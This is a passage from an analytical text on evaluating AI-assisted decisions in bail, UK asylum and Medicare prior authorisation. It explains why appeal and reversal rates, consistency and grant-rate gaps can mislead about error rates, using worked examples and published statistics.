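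In an ordinary court, one judge decides each bail case, but in appeal courts several judges often vote on the same case. Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* uses these votes to measure how often the generally stricter of two judges was more lenient in a particular case. The table covers cases in which judges disagreed.

| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
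| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| A stricter judge was more lenient than a milder colleague | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Judges voting harshly were milder on average than the others | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| The most lenient judge was harsher than some colleague | 26% | 11% | 7% |

Strict monotonicity clearly fails. The second row of percentages measures violations of a weaker condition, average monotonicity, under which the judges who would detain a given person must be stricter on average than those who would not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain why this is enough for the usual estimates of a decision's effect. With many judges, each person figures in many comparisons, and a few comparisons can go the wrong way as long as the person's overall contribution to the estimate goes the right way. Violations were much rarer by this standard, and the resulting bias was small. BI's summary of the research,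 *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), calls the findings a "green light" for studies based on randomly assigned judges.

That is too sweeping for the methods in this section, which rely heavily on the most lenient judge. The last row of the table is the relevant one for these methods. In São Paulo, the most lenient judge was harsher than a colleague in more than a quarter of the cases. Sigstad calculates how far this could throw off an estimate that uses that judge as its reference point. If a decision changed the outcome by 0.3 in ordinary cases and 0.6 in these exceptions, the estimate would be off by about 0.06, a fifth of the ordinary effect. An estimate that compared only the strictest judge with the most lenient would be off by 0.02.

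Appeal panels are also an imperfect guide to bail courts. They hear harder legal questions, and their members may influence one another, so two judges sitting alone could disagree more often or in different ways. In *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie test for violations in ordinary courts, using pretrial detention in New York. Two judges with the same release rate should have the same results if they rank defendants identically. Different results mean that monotonicity or exclusion has failed, but they don't show which. Angelova and colleagues found that defendants' misconduct varied considerably among judges with equal release rates, as one would expect if judges differ in skill.

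A more common check is whether judges who are strict about one type of crime are also strict about others. Sigstad applied this check to the appeal courts, treating each vote as a separate case. The courts passed, but the check had missed violations in at least a third of the disagreements.

Extrapolation avoids this problem, as Arnold and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues both stress, because it uses average rates of misconduct, regardless of which individuals each judge would detain. Differences in skill can still distort the trend. If the most lenient judges on a rota happen to be the most skilful, their released defendants will behave unusually well, so the trend will look too flat and the estimated misconduct rate under full release will be too low.

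### Evaluating a tool that officials already use

Leniency designs rely on disagreement between officials, which a tool may reduce by giving them all the same recommendation. In Dane County, bail decisions varied less when the judge had the printout. Suppose judges released between 70 and 90 per cent of defendants before a tool arrived, and between 78 and 82 per cent afterwards. The highest release rate that contraction can test falls from 90 to 82 per cent. Extrapolation is affected more, because it has to extend a trend seen over 4 percentage points across the remaining 18. If chance changes the difference between the strictest and the most lenient judge's reoffending rates by one point, the estimate for full release moves by 4.5 points, compared with half a point before.

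The average difference between lenient and strict judges can also hide a lack of variation among the people who matter most, those with high scores. If every judge follows a recommendation to detain, nobody with a high score is released, and the records contain no evidence on whether the recommendation is right. Angelova and colleagues found that release rates dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain, but judges overrode the tool often enough to make the study possible. An agency that makes officials justify every override to a manager will have fewer overrides, which makes its decisions more consistent but leaves it with less evidence about its tool.

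Records from before deployment are usually more varied, and an agency can use them to test a tool that nobody has used yet. Such a test is cheap, quick and harmless to the people concerned, and it can rule out a tool that would have done worse than existing officials. But it shows how a rule would have performed if officials had followed it, which they may not do in practice. They may defer to a high score because they fear blame for ignoring it, or put in less effort because the tool has already processed the file, and old decisions don't reflect these reactions.

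Data from a live tool can still answer some questions without any assumption about how officials chose. One such question, which arises in American discrimination law, is whether an institution could replace its algorithm with one that is as accurate and less discriminatory. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm one of the best available. If none would, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both of the groups they compare and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

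Two algorithms can sometimes be compared even when some outcomes are missing. Suppose the current algorithm would detain 100 people whom judges released, 30 of whom reoffended, and an alternative would detain a different 100 whom judges also released, 60 of whom reoffended. If the two algorithms agree about everyone else, the people with missing outcomes add the same amount to both totals and don't affect the comparison. The guarantee covers only one measure of fairness, the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. In October 2026 the researchers were still preparing their software and applications to real data.

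None of these methods suits a summarising tool, because it makes no recommendations and so gives the evaluator no rule to apply to past cases. The methods also work only when the lenient decision reveals whether it was correct, which is true of releasing a defendant but not of granting asylum. If one official grants 80 per cent of claims and another grants 50 per cent of similar claims, at least one of them is applying the wrong standard, but following up the people they accepted will not show which one.

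## What appeals and reversals say about error

Many people who are refused asylum appeal to a tribunal. Appeals seem to offer what the methods described so far lack, since a judge who had no part in the refusal re-examines the case, often after hearing the applicant in person, and the government publishes the results. If judges overturn fewer of an institution's decisions after it adopts an AI tool, that alone does not show that its decisions have improved, though the institution will be tempted to think so.

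### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

People who discuss appeals often slide between four quantities.

| Quantity | Definition | Does anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong refusals as a share of all refusals | No |
| Appeal rate | Appeals as a share of all refusals | Yes |
| Reversal rate | Successful appeals as a share of decided appeals | Yes |
| Reversals per decision | Successful appeals as a share of all refusals | Yes, if someone links appeals to decisions |

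A formula connects them. Let e be the error rate. Let w be the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and r the share of rightly refused people who appeal. The reviewer, who may be a judge or another official, overturns a wrong refusal with probability c and a right one, by mistake, with probability d. If the reviewer decides every appeal, then

appeal rate = e × w + (1 − e) × r

reversals per decision = e × w × c + (1 − e) × r × d

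reversal rate = reversals per decision ÷ appeal rate.

The institution can observe the left-hand side of each line, but the third line follows from the other two, which leaves two independent equations for five unknowns.

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that tribunals overturned 67 per cent of the decisions they heard on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in January to March 2026, but only 43 per cent of those on Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit. These percentages alone don't show whether officials make more mistakes about disability, whether people wrongly refused Universal Credit are less likely to appeal, or whether disability claimants are better at bringing new medical evidence to the hearing.

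### How errors can rise while every appeal figure improves

Suppose that an agency refuses 1,000 people before it adopts an AI tool, and 200 of the refusals are wrong. Half of the wrongly refused people appeal, and so do a quarter of the rightly refused. After the agency adopts the tool, 300 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, but only a quarter of each group appeals. Suppose also that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

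| Per 1,000 refusals | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 300 |
| Appeals by wrongly refused people, all successful | 100 | 75 |
| Appeals by rightly refused people, all unsuccessful | 200 | 175 |
| Appeal rate | 30% | 25% |
| Reversal rate | 33% | 30% |
| Reversals per decision | 10% | 7.5% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody corrects | 100 | 225 |

The agency could truthfully announce that fewer people were appealing, fewer appeals were succeeding and judges were overturning a quarter fewer of its decisions, even though wrong refusals had risen by half and the number that went uncorrected had more than doubled.

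The appeal figures put bounds on the error rate if the judges' rulings are always correct. Before the tool, judges found 100 refusals wrong and 200 right, and nobody checked the other 700, so the error rate was somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent. With the tool, it was between 7.5 and 82.5 per cent. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so they can't show which period had the lower error rate.

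The formula also shows how much appeal behaviour would have to change to undo the apparent improvement. With a perfect reviewer, the number of wrong refusals is the number of reversals divided by w, the share of wrongly refused people who appeal. Reversals fell by a quarter, so errors fell only if w fell by less than a quarter. In the example w fell by half, so wrong refusals rose. This change was hard to see in the overall appeal rate, which dropped only from 30 to 25 per cent because most appeals came from rightly refused people, whose behaviour did not change.

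A manager who concludes from a fall in reversals that decisions have improved assumes that wrongly refused people are as likely to appeal as before, that wrongly lenient decisions have not become more common, that someone has counted the appeals that ended without a hearing, that the figures cover decisions made with the tool, and that reviewers are as good at finding errors as they used to be. In the example, only the first assumption was false, and that was enough to make the conclusion false.

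### Who appeals

Whether a refused person appeals depends on more than the merits of the case. Refused asylum seekers in Britain have 14 days to appeal, and AIDA reports that most appellants cannot find a legal aid lawyer. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) cites Home Office evidence that 68 per cent of people refused in 2024-25 appealed, although the department warns that its appeals data are unreliable and the figure may change. Even at that high rate, no judge will look at about a third of refusals. Some of those people will have accepted that their claim was weak, while others will have missed the deadline or failed to understand the letter.

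AI could change who appeals. A tool that drafts refusal letters may produce more fluent and confident reasons, which could persuade a wrongly refused person that an appeal is pointless. It could also encourage that person to appeal, if clearer reasons make a factual mistake easier to spot. Tuckett found that officials had already used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in asylum decision letters and interviews, and 38 of the 252 decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey said they had used AI tools other than the two the Home Office had piloted.

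People who are refused can use AI too. In the earlier example, the agency made 1,000 refusals before it had the tool, and 200 of them were errors. If chatbots made appeals so easy to write that three-quarters of the people refused appealed, judges would hear 750 appeals and allow 150. The reversal rate would fall from 33 to 20 per cent, while reversals per decision would rise from 10 to 15 per cent. Officials would appear to have improved on the first measure and got worse on the second, even though their decisions had not changed.

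*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, a classic 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, argues that when both sides in a civil lawsuit can foresee how a court would rule, they settle to save the cost of a trial. The disputes left for the court are the close ones, so each side should win about half of them, whatever the law says and however often defendants are at fault. Suppose an agency makes 100 obviously wrong refusals and 100 borderline ones, concedes the obvious errors as soon as someone complains, and fights the rest. Judges will overturn about 50 of the borderline refusals. If the agency doubles its obvious errors, the reversal rate in court will still be about 50%.

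The prediction of a 50% reversal rate assumes that both sides have about the same amount at stake and are about equally good at predicting the outcome. Asylum appeals do not meet these conditions, because a refugee risks far more than the Home Office does and often has no lawyer to advise on the odds. The reversal rate still depends on which appeals the two sides leave for judges to decide, so a change in their choices can move it as easily as a change in the decisions being appealed.

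The borders inspectorate made the same point about a different remedy in a second inspection. In 2014 Parliament abolished the right of appeal for most immigration decisions other than asylum and human rights claims. People who think the Home Office has made a mistake about a student visa, for example, can pay £80 for an administrative review, in which another Home Office official looks for casework errors. Tuckett (2026), *An inspection of Administrative Reviews*, reports a suggestion made to inspectors that the rate at which reviews overturn decisions indicates the quality of the original decisions. According to the foreword, the previous chief inspector, David Bolt, accepts this only if the quality of the reviews is assured and dissatisfied applicants regard the system as an efficient and effective remedy.

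Those two conditions correspond closely to the reviewer's accuracy and the appeal rates in the formula. The second is in doubt because the Home Office now tells applicants that a review can take 12 months or more. It used to aim for 28 days, but since 2021 it has in effect dropped that standard for all but some decisions made at the border. A student whose course starts in September has little reason to pay for an answer the following summer. The Home Office also treats a review as withdrawn if the applicant leaves the country, makes a new application or asks for their passport back in order to travel. People with somewhere else to go will therefore be under-represented among the completed reviews, and their refusals were not necessarily more accurate.

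### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Someone who receives a benefit, a visa or refugee status by mistake does not appeal. In 2025 the Home Office's own casework team judged some asylum grants to be poorly evidenced, and these were found because staff looked for them.

A tool can therefore cut reversals just by making officials more lenient. Suppose officials decide 2,000 asylum claims, of which 1,100 are well founded. Without the tool, they refuse 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and wrongly grant 100. With the tool, they refuse 700, 100 of them wrongly, and wrongly grant 300. Wrong refusals have halved, so reversals will roughly halve too if appeal behaviour stays the same, but total mistakes have risen from 300 to 400. Whether the tool has helped depends on the loss ratio ℓ. The new pattern is better only if a wrongly harsh decision is more than twice as bad as a wrongly lenient one. Many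 people would accept that ratio for asylum, where a wrong refusal can lead to torture, but someone looking only at the appeal figures would not see that there was a choice to make.

A tool that makes officials suspicious of everyone will increase refusals, and the additional people refused may have stronger cases than those who would have been refused anyway. The reversal rate would then rise because officials were wrongly refusing more people, but an evaluator who looked only at refusals would miss any accompanying fall in wrongful grants.

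### Appeals that end before a judge decides them

In 2025, British judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals and reversed the refusal in 39.5 per cent of them. This rate leaves out appeals that closed without a judge's decision, so it does not show that two in five refusals were wrong, although people often quote it that way. The tribunal closed 26,067 asylum appeals that year, and AIDA gives enough information to estimate what happened to those that judges did not decide.

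| How asylum appeals ended in 2025 | Approximate number | Share of closed appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Judge allowed the appeal | 5,600 | 21% |
| Judge dismissed the appeal | 8,500 | 33% |
| Appeal withdrawn | 8,100 | 31% |
| Ended in other ways | 3,900 | 15% |

The numbers are approximate because the 39.5 per cent is an average of quarterly percentages, according to AIDA's notes on the statistics. The withdrawn appeals are important because in the vast majority of them the Home Office withdrew its refusal, intending either to grant asylum after security checks or to decide the claim again.

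Withdrawals rose from 17 per cent of closed appeals in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the last. Quinn (2026), reporting for the broadcaster LBC, notes that the reversal rate fell over roughly the same period, with judges allowing 36 per cent of asylum appeals in October to December 2025, down from 46 per cent a year earlier and the lowest share since 2015. This drop does not necessarily mean that refusals improved.

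The share of appeals that judges allow would also fall if the Home Office had started conceding more of its weakest cases. Suppose there are 100 appeals against refusals, 50 of which are wrong. If the department withdraws ten of the wrong refusals, judges allow 40 of the remaining 90 appeals, or 44 per cent. If it withdraws 30, they allow 20 of the remaining 70, or 29 per cent, even though the original decisions are the same. We can't tell whether this accounts for the whole fall, because nobody has published the reasons for withdrawals.

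Counting every withdrawal as an error would overstate the error rate. A separate team, the Pre Appeals Review Unit, examines a limited number of refusals before they reach the tribunal. Tuckett reports that 74 per cent of the refusals it withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partially flawed. The unit therefore withdrew about a quarter for some other reason, and a partially flawed refusal may still have reached the right outcome. The Home Office can also refuse a claim again after a withdrawal. In the case behind the Upper Tribunal's *UKUT 00079* (2026), the Home Office's communications led an asylum applicant to expect refugee status, the tribunal treated the appeal as withdrawn, and the Home Office then refused the claim again.

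Combining these figures with the 68 per cent appeal rate gives a rough picture of what happens to every 100 refusals. About 32 people do not appeal. Judges allow about 15 appeals and dismiss about 22, about 21 end in withdrawal, and about 10 end in some other way. The 39.5 per cent reversal rate therefore amounts to about 15 reversals per 100 refusals. If 74 per cent of withdrawals reflected a flawed decision, as in the pre-appeal unit's cases, counting those too would raise the figure to about 30. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because most appeals that ended in 2025 concerned refusals from earlier years, so the calculation combines different groups of people.

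Even so, it helps with a comparison that critics of the Home Office often make. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a newsletter post on the department's quality figures, sets the 6 per cent of decisions that internal checks classed as incorrect against the 39 per cent of appeals that judges allowed in July to September 2025. The first percentage is of all decisions, including grants, and the second is only of decided appeals. Refusals were 59 per cent of initial decisions in 2025, so if every incorrect decision had been a refusal, about 10 per cent of refusals would have been incorrect. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between 10 per cent at most and 15 to 30 per cent. That gap is much narrower than the one between 6 and 39 per cent, but still wide enough to support the suspicion in the newsletter that the internal checks are too generous.

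The Home Office also publishes a figure that avoids most of these problems. Its *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026) follows the claims made in each year to their latest outcome, including appeals and reconsiderations. For claims made between 2007 and 2020, the final grant rate was on average 21 percentage points higher than the initial one. If officials first granted 35 of every 100 claims and 56 ended in a grant, about a third of the 65 refusals became grants. The figure covers every claim that received a decision, whether or not a judge heard an appeal, so an evaluator could usefully calculate it for decisions made with and without AI.

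### Waiting for the results

Appeal figures lag behind the decisions under review. The Ministry of Justice reports that asylum appeals closed in January to March 2026 took an average of 67 weeks. The Home Office's summary tool entered operational use in April 2026, so at that pace a typical appeal against a refusal made that month would be decided in the summer of 2027. Until then, any change in the reversal rate will mostly reflect refusals made before officials had the tool.

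Cohort figures can mislead while appeals are still pending. In the edition with data up to July 2026, the Home Office reports a gap between initial and latest grant rates of 8 to 29 percentage points for claims made from 2007 to 2022. In the earlier edition, which covered claims up to 2020, the smallest gap was 17 points. Many people refused on recent claims are still waiting for a hearing, so the narrower gap for those claims does not show that initial decisions have become more reliable.

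While evaluators wait for appeal results, the effects of other changes can be confused with those of a tool. According to the UK government's *Asylum appeals target launched for faster removals* (2026), from 12 August 2026 the tribunal is expected to hear new appeals within 24 weeks if they come from people in asylum accommodation or receiving asylum support, or from foreign offenders who are not in detention. If the tribunal meets that target, the first appeal results from AI-assisted refusals will come disproportionately from those groups. In April to June 2026, the quarter in which the summary tool went live, the Ministry of Justice recorded 21 per cent fewer new immigration and asylum appeals than a year earlier. That fall is not clear evidence of the tool's effect, because the total includes many cases unrelated to asylum, and appeals also fall when officials make fewer refusals.

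The right answer may also change during the delay between the refusal and the hearing. British judges assess the risk to an asylum seeker at the time of the hearing, so a refusal can be right when an official makes it and wrong a year later, or the other way round. In the extreme example of Syria, officials granted 98 per cent of claims in 2024 and 9 per cent in 2025. A Syrian who was wrongly refused in 2024 might well lose an appeal in 2026, and the statistics would record the refusal as sound. The National Audit Office adds that a long wait makes it more likely that an applicant has built a life in Britain, which can itself be a ground for staying. The available data do not show how many asylum appellants got permission to stay for that reason.

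### Reviewers who err or defer

The worked example assumed a perfect reviewer, but a fallible one could produce the same figures. If judges overturn 80 per cent of wrong refusals and 10 per cent of right ones, then of the 300 appeals made before the tool was introduced, they allow 80 from wrongly refused people and 20 from rightly refused people. The total is still 100 and the reversal rate is still 33 per cent, but the judges have made 40 mistakes, rejecting 20 appeals they should have allowed and allowing 20 they should have rejected.

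Reviewers may also reach a different result because they have different information. The asylum tribunal can consider evidence that the official never had, such as a medical report on scars or a document that arrived late. A reversal based on that evidence may correct the outcome without showing that the official handled the original file badly. Such cases should count as errors when evaluating whether refugees receive protection, but they mostly add noise when evaluating whether a tool helps officials use the evidence they have.

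A lack of legal help has the opposite effect. Free Movement, a website for immigration lawyers, argues in its *Briefing* on the asylum system that the growing number of unrepresented appellants will push the success rate down, because people without lawyers struggle to identify the arguments and evidence that would win their case. This lowers c in the formula, so a shortage of lawyers could make the Home Office's decisions look better.

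An AI tool can affect the reviewer directly. A judge who knows that an official used an approved system may be more reluctant to disagree, and a tidy account of the evidence in a refusal letter may make gaps harder to notice. If judges went from overturning every wrong refusal to overturning 70 per cent of them, reversals in the example would fall from 100 to 70 with no change in the officials' decisions. The effect could be stronger if the tribunal used a summarising tool that tended to omit the same kinds of detail as the officials' tool, since the judge would be likely to miss the passage that the official missed.

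Reviewers' independence can also affect reversal rates. When Parliament replaced appeals with administrative reviews, some members doubted that officials would overturn their own department's decisions often enough. In its first report, in 2016, the inspectorate found no sign of bias but had trouble confirming that the people reviewing overseas and border decisions were separate from those who had made them. The government has since proposed replacing the tribunal with a new appeals body for asylum cases. If that happens while officials are adopting AI, the reversal rates before and after the change will come from different reviewers as well as different decisions.

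### Medicare denials and the people who never appeal

A high reversal rate can reveal little when hardly anyone appeals, as in American health insurance. About half the members of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, choose a private plan under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, compiles the results from the insurers' reports to the government.

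| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 46 million | 50 million |
| Requests denied, fully or partly | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Denials appealed | 9.9% | 11.7% |
| Appeals that overturned the denial, fully or partly | 83.2% | 81.7% |
| Reversals per denial | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Reversals per request | 0.61% | 0.61% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Between the two years, the reversal rate fell slightly, reversals per denial rose, and reversals per request did not change, so an insurer could choose whichever figure supported its argument.

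The 82 per cent reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, and nearly nine in ten denials in 2023 were not. Even if every reversal corrected a true error, these figures alone would allow the share of all denials that were wrong to be anywhere from about 10 to 98 per cent. Some reversals probably did not correct an error, because a doctor may have left out a document the first time and supplied it on appeal. On the other hand, patients who were too ill to appeal may have had strong claims to treatment.

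In 2023 the families of two deceased patients made the same inference when they sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over nH Predict, an AI tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the tool had a 90 per cent error rate, because more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. Taken at face value, the two allegations show that at least 0.18 per cent of the denials were wrong. They support a 90 per cent error rate only if the patients who did not appeal had cases as strong as those who did. The low appeal rate is still worrying, because it means that few of the insurer's mistakes would be challenged.

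In January 2026, Medicare began a six-state pilot called WISeR in its traditional programme, which has seldom required prior authorisation. Private companies use AI and other technology to screen requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste. A human clinician must make any decision to deny a request, so the pilot, at least formally, tests clinicians working with AI. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to deny care and little reason to make denials easy to challenge. A low number of reversals would therefore be weak evidence that their denials were sound. The evaluators would also need to know how often doctors gave up seeking approval, and whether the patients needed the treatment.

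### When appeals can show an improvement

Appeals become much more informative if an institution randomises which cases get the AI, as Dane County did with its risk score. Changes in the tribunal or in country conditions then affect both groups equally, and the evaluator can follow each group's appeals for the same length of time. The evaluator should count reversals per case assigned to each group rather than per refusal. The tool may change who gets refused, so refused people in one group might have stronger claims than those in the other, and comparing only them would lose the benefit of randomising.

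With a perfect reviewer and unchanged appeal behaviour, the calculation is simple:

change in reversals per case = w × change in wrong refusals per case.

If half of wrongly refused people appeal, and reversals fall by 2.5 per 100 cases, the tool has prevented five wrong refusals per 100. An evaluator who does not know what share appeal can still conclude that the tool has prevented at least 2.5. If reviewers sometimes overturn correct refusals, the evaluator also has to account for any change in the number of those reversals.

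The largest study of this kind examined decisions by human judges rather than AI. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected between 5 and 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for a quality review meant to measure accuracy and reduce reversals. Full-time lawyers checked the drafts, and when they found a legal error they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader and colleagues, used internal data on nearly 600,000 cases to compare reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones.

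Ho and colleagues found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the next court or how often that court reversed the decision. Random selection made the two groups of veterans alike, so a difference in who chose to appeal is an unlikely explanation. The sample was large enough to give precise estimates, unlike the bail trial in Dane County, where a useful improvement could have gone undetected. From internal records, they concluded that the programme was ineffective by design, because reporting a high accuracy score conflicted with finding and correcting errors. The Board could report that more than 90 per cent of its decisions were accurate while the court sent back most of those it reviewed. Both figures could be right, since veterans appeal only some decisions, but the lack of any effect on reversals suggests the reviewers were not catching the errors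 the court cared about. The study could not detect wrongly lenient decisions, because the government cannot appeal when the Board decides in a veteran's favour.

An AI tool is harder to evaluate this way than a hidden quality check, because it may change the letter the applicant receives. An institution can reduce the problem by using the same refusal letter format in both groups, giving everyone the same information about how to appeal, and not telling the reviewer which group a case came from. It can then compare how many people appealed, how many had a lawyer and how many gave up before the hearing. A similar overall appeal rate is reassuring but not conclusive, because a drop in appeals among wrongly refused people may barely change the overall rate when most refusals are correct.

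A more direct check is to offer to pay for legal help for a random half of the refused people in each group. Suppose that without the offer, 68 of every 100 refused people appeal and 15 win, while with it 85 appeal and 22 win. The offer has uncovered up to seven more wrong refusals in every 100, some among people who would not otherwise have appealed and some among people who would have appealed and lost. If it uncovered far more in the AI group than in the other, the ordinary appeal figures would have understated the errors made with the tool.

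A trial would need about 2,000 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in reversals from 10 to 7.5 per 100 cases. The Home Office's summary pilot was far smaller. If about half of its logged cases were refusals, and judges would normally overturn 15 per cent of those, following up the appeals could reliably detect only changes of about 16 percentage points or more. The department might also have struggled to link the records. Tuckett reports that, since moving to a new casework system, Atlas, the department had been unable to give its decision-making units data on appeal outcomes, although it expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

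A single appeal can be useful even before there are enough cases for a comparison. If a judge finds that an official overlooked an account of torture, someone can check whether the AI summary left it out and whether the same omission appears in other files. This check doesn't need an estimate of the error rate, but it requires the institution to keep the summary that the official saw. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office had no formal approach to learning from successful appeals, though some teams reviewed them occasionally.

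## Independent second decisions and what disagreement shows

Appeals test only the refusals that people challenge, and the judge has normally read the official's reasons. An institution can avoid both limits by picking grants and refusals at random and having another official decide each case again, without seeing the first decision or knowing whether the first official used AI. This blinded re-decision may be the only check available for most asylum decisions. It measures how often two officials disagree, but estimating how often they are wrong requires assumptions that may not hold when officials use an AI tool.

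### Consistent decisions can be wrong

Consistency is how often officials who work in the same way would reach the same decision on the same case. Agreement is how often their decisions match those of a chosen comparison, such as a senior colleague or a panel of experts. Accuracy is how often their decisions are correct.

Suppose two officials and a senior colleague each decide the same 100 claims. The senior colleague gets 20 wrong. Without a tool, each official gets ten wrong, and no two of the three make a mistake on the same claim. The agency then introduces a tool trained on the senior colleague's decisions, and both officials follow it and make the same 20 mistakes. Later one official learns to catch those mistakes, and eventually both do.

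| | Consistency between the officials | Agreement with the senior colleague | Officials' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Both follow the tool | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| One official catches its mistakes | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Both catch its mistakes | 100% | 80% | 100% |

After the tool is introduced, consistency and agreement become perfect, but the number of mistakes doubles. When one official starts correcting the mistakes, accuracy rises while consistency and agreement fall. When the second official starts correcting them too, consistency recovers but agreement falls again, because the senior colleague is still wrong about 20 claims.

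Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, assesses courts by how often judges would differ, how often the law leaves the result open and how often judges get it wrong. In Fischman's example, a court's two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge who is always right joins them, inconsistency rises and errors fall. So a tool that makes officials more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Consistency still has some value of its own, because people can predict how the law will treat them and the outcome of a claim depends less on who decides it.

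### What different grant rates imply

An evaluator can learn something about how often two officials would disagree even if they never decide the same claims. Suppose an office assigns claims at random, and one official grants 30 per cent while another grants 70 per cent. They would disagree least if the lenient official granted every claim that the strict one would grant. Even then, they would decide 40 claims in every 100 differently. They could also disagree about every claim, if one would grant exactly those the other would refuse.

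In general, if the grant rates are p and q, the share of cases that the two would decide differently lies between

|p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

If every claim has one right answer, at least one of the two officials must be wrong whenever they disagree. In the example, they would disagree on 40 of 100 claims, so at least 40 of their 200 decisions would be wrong, an average error rate of at least 20 per cent. The rate could be much higher, because both could also be wrong about the other 60 claims. The calculation doesn't show which official makes more mistakes.

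The real rate of disagreement is usually above the minimum. Fischman illustrates this with two US Supreme Court justices, whose disagreements are on record because they vote on the same cases. Between 2000 and 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. Given those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41 per cent.

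### Cases where neither answer is wrong

Fischman calls the share of cases with no single right answer indeterminacy. When the law permits either result, two officials can reach opposite decisions without either of them being wrong, so the minimum error rate falls. For two officials with equal caseloads, it is

(|p − q| − share of indeterminate cases) ÷ 2,

or zero if the result is negative. With grant rates of 30 and 70 per cent, the officials must be wrong at least 20 per cent of the time if every claim has one right answer and at least 10 per cent if a fifth of claims are indeterminate. They could both be right every time if 40 per cent are. The grant rates can't show which of these is true.

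Fischman applied a version of the formula for many judges to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, the strictest granted 2 per cent and the most lenient 89 per cent. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about between 29 and 52 per cent of the claims. At least 20 per cent of the decisions were wrong if every claim had one right answer, and at least 10 per cent were wrong if a fifth of the claims had two acceptable answers. The judges could have made no mistakes only if the law allowed either decision in at least 84 per cent of the claims, which is hard to believe because these claims depend largely on whether the applicant's account of persecution is true.

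Fischman's category covers questions that have no answer and, on some theories of law, questions whose answer nobody can know. Evaluators of AI should distinguish the two, because a tool that found another document in the file could correct a mistake about whether a woman was imprisoned, but no tool could make a decision more accurate where the law permits either answer.

The bound can show that an office makes mistakes, but not that a tool has reduced them. Suppose two officials grant 30 and 70 per cent of claims before they have a tool, and 45 and 55 per cent afterwards. The minimum error rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent, but the actual error rate may have gone up if the tool steered both officials towards the same mistakes. They could have disagreed on 40 to 100 per cent of claims before the tool and on 10 to 100 per cent afterwards. Fischman warns that such ranges will typically overlap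 and so cannot show whether a reform reduced inconsistency. Small caseloads also inflate the estimated minimum, because chance makes the grant rates of equally strict officials differ.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If two officials decide the same cases independently, the evaluator can observe their disagreement instead of putting bounds on it. Under some strong assumptions, it is then possible to calculate how accurate they are. Suppose that each official is right with probability a, whatever the case, and that one official's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

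agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

If two officials decide independently and each is right 90 per cent of the time, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 per cent of cases. Evaluators who observe 82 per cent agreement can infer 90 per cent accuracy if they assume that the officials do better than chance, because 10 per cent accuracy would produce the same agreement. The method tolerates some difference between the officials. If one were right 95 per cent of the time, 82 per cent agreement would imply that the other was right about 86 per cent of the time, and their average accuracy would still be about 90 per cent.

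With three officials, the evaluator can estimate each one's accuracy separately. Suppose A and B agree on 86 per cent of cases, A and C on 77 per cent, and B and C on 74 per cent. The only better-than-chance accuracies that produce those figures are 95 per cent for A, 90 for B and 80 for C. The estimate for A is the highest because B and C each agree with A more often than with each other.

Dawid and Skene developed the general method in 1979 for doctors who record different answers from the same patients. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority view, and estimates how often each doctor departs from it. It then re-estimates the likely answers, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

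Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can estimate the accuracy of two diagnostic tests without knowing who has the disease, if they use both tests on two populations in which the disease is not equally common. For asylum, this would mean two officials deciding the same claims from two nationalities, one with a larger share of well-founded claims than the other. For each nationality, the evaluator counts the claims that both officials grant, those that only the first grants and those that only the second grants. These six counts are enough to solve for six unknowns: the share of well-founded claims in each nationality, and each official's chances of refusing a well-founded claim and granting an unfounded one. But each official has to be equally accurate for both nationalities, which is unlikely if they know one country much better than the other.

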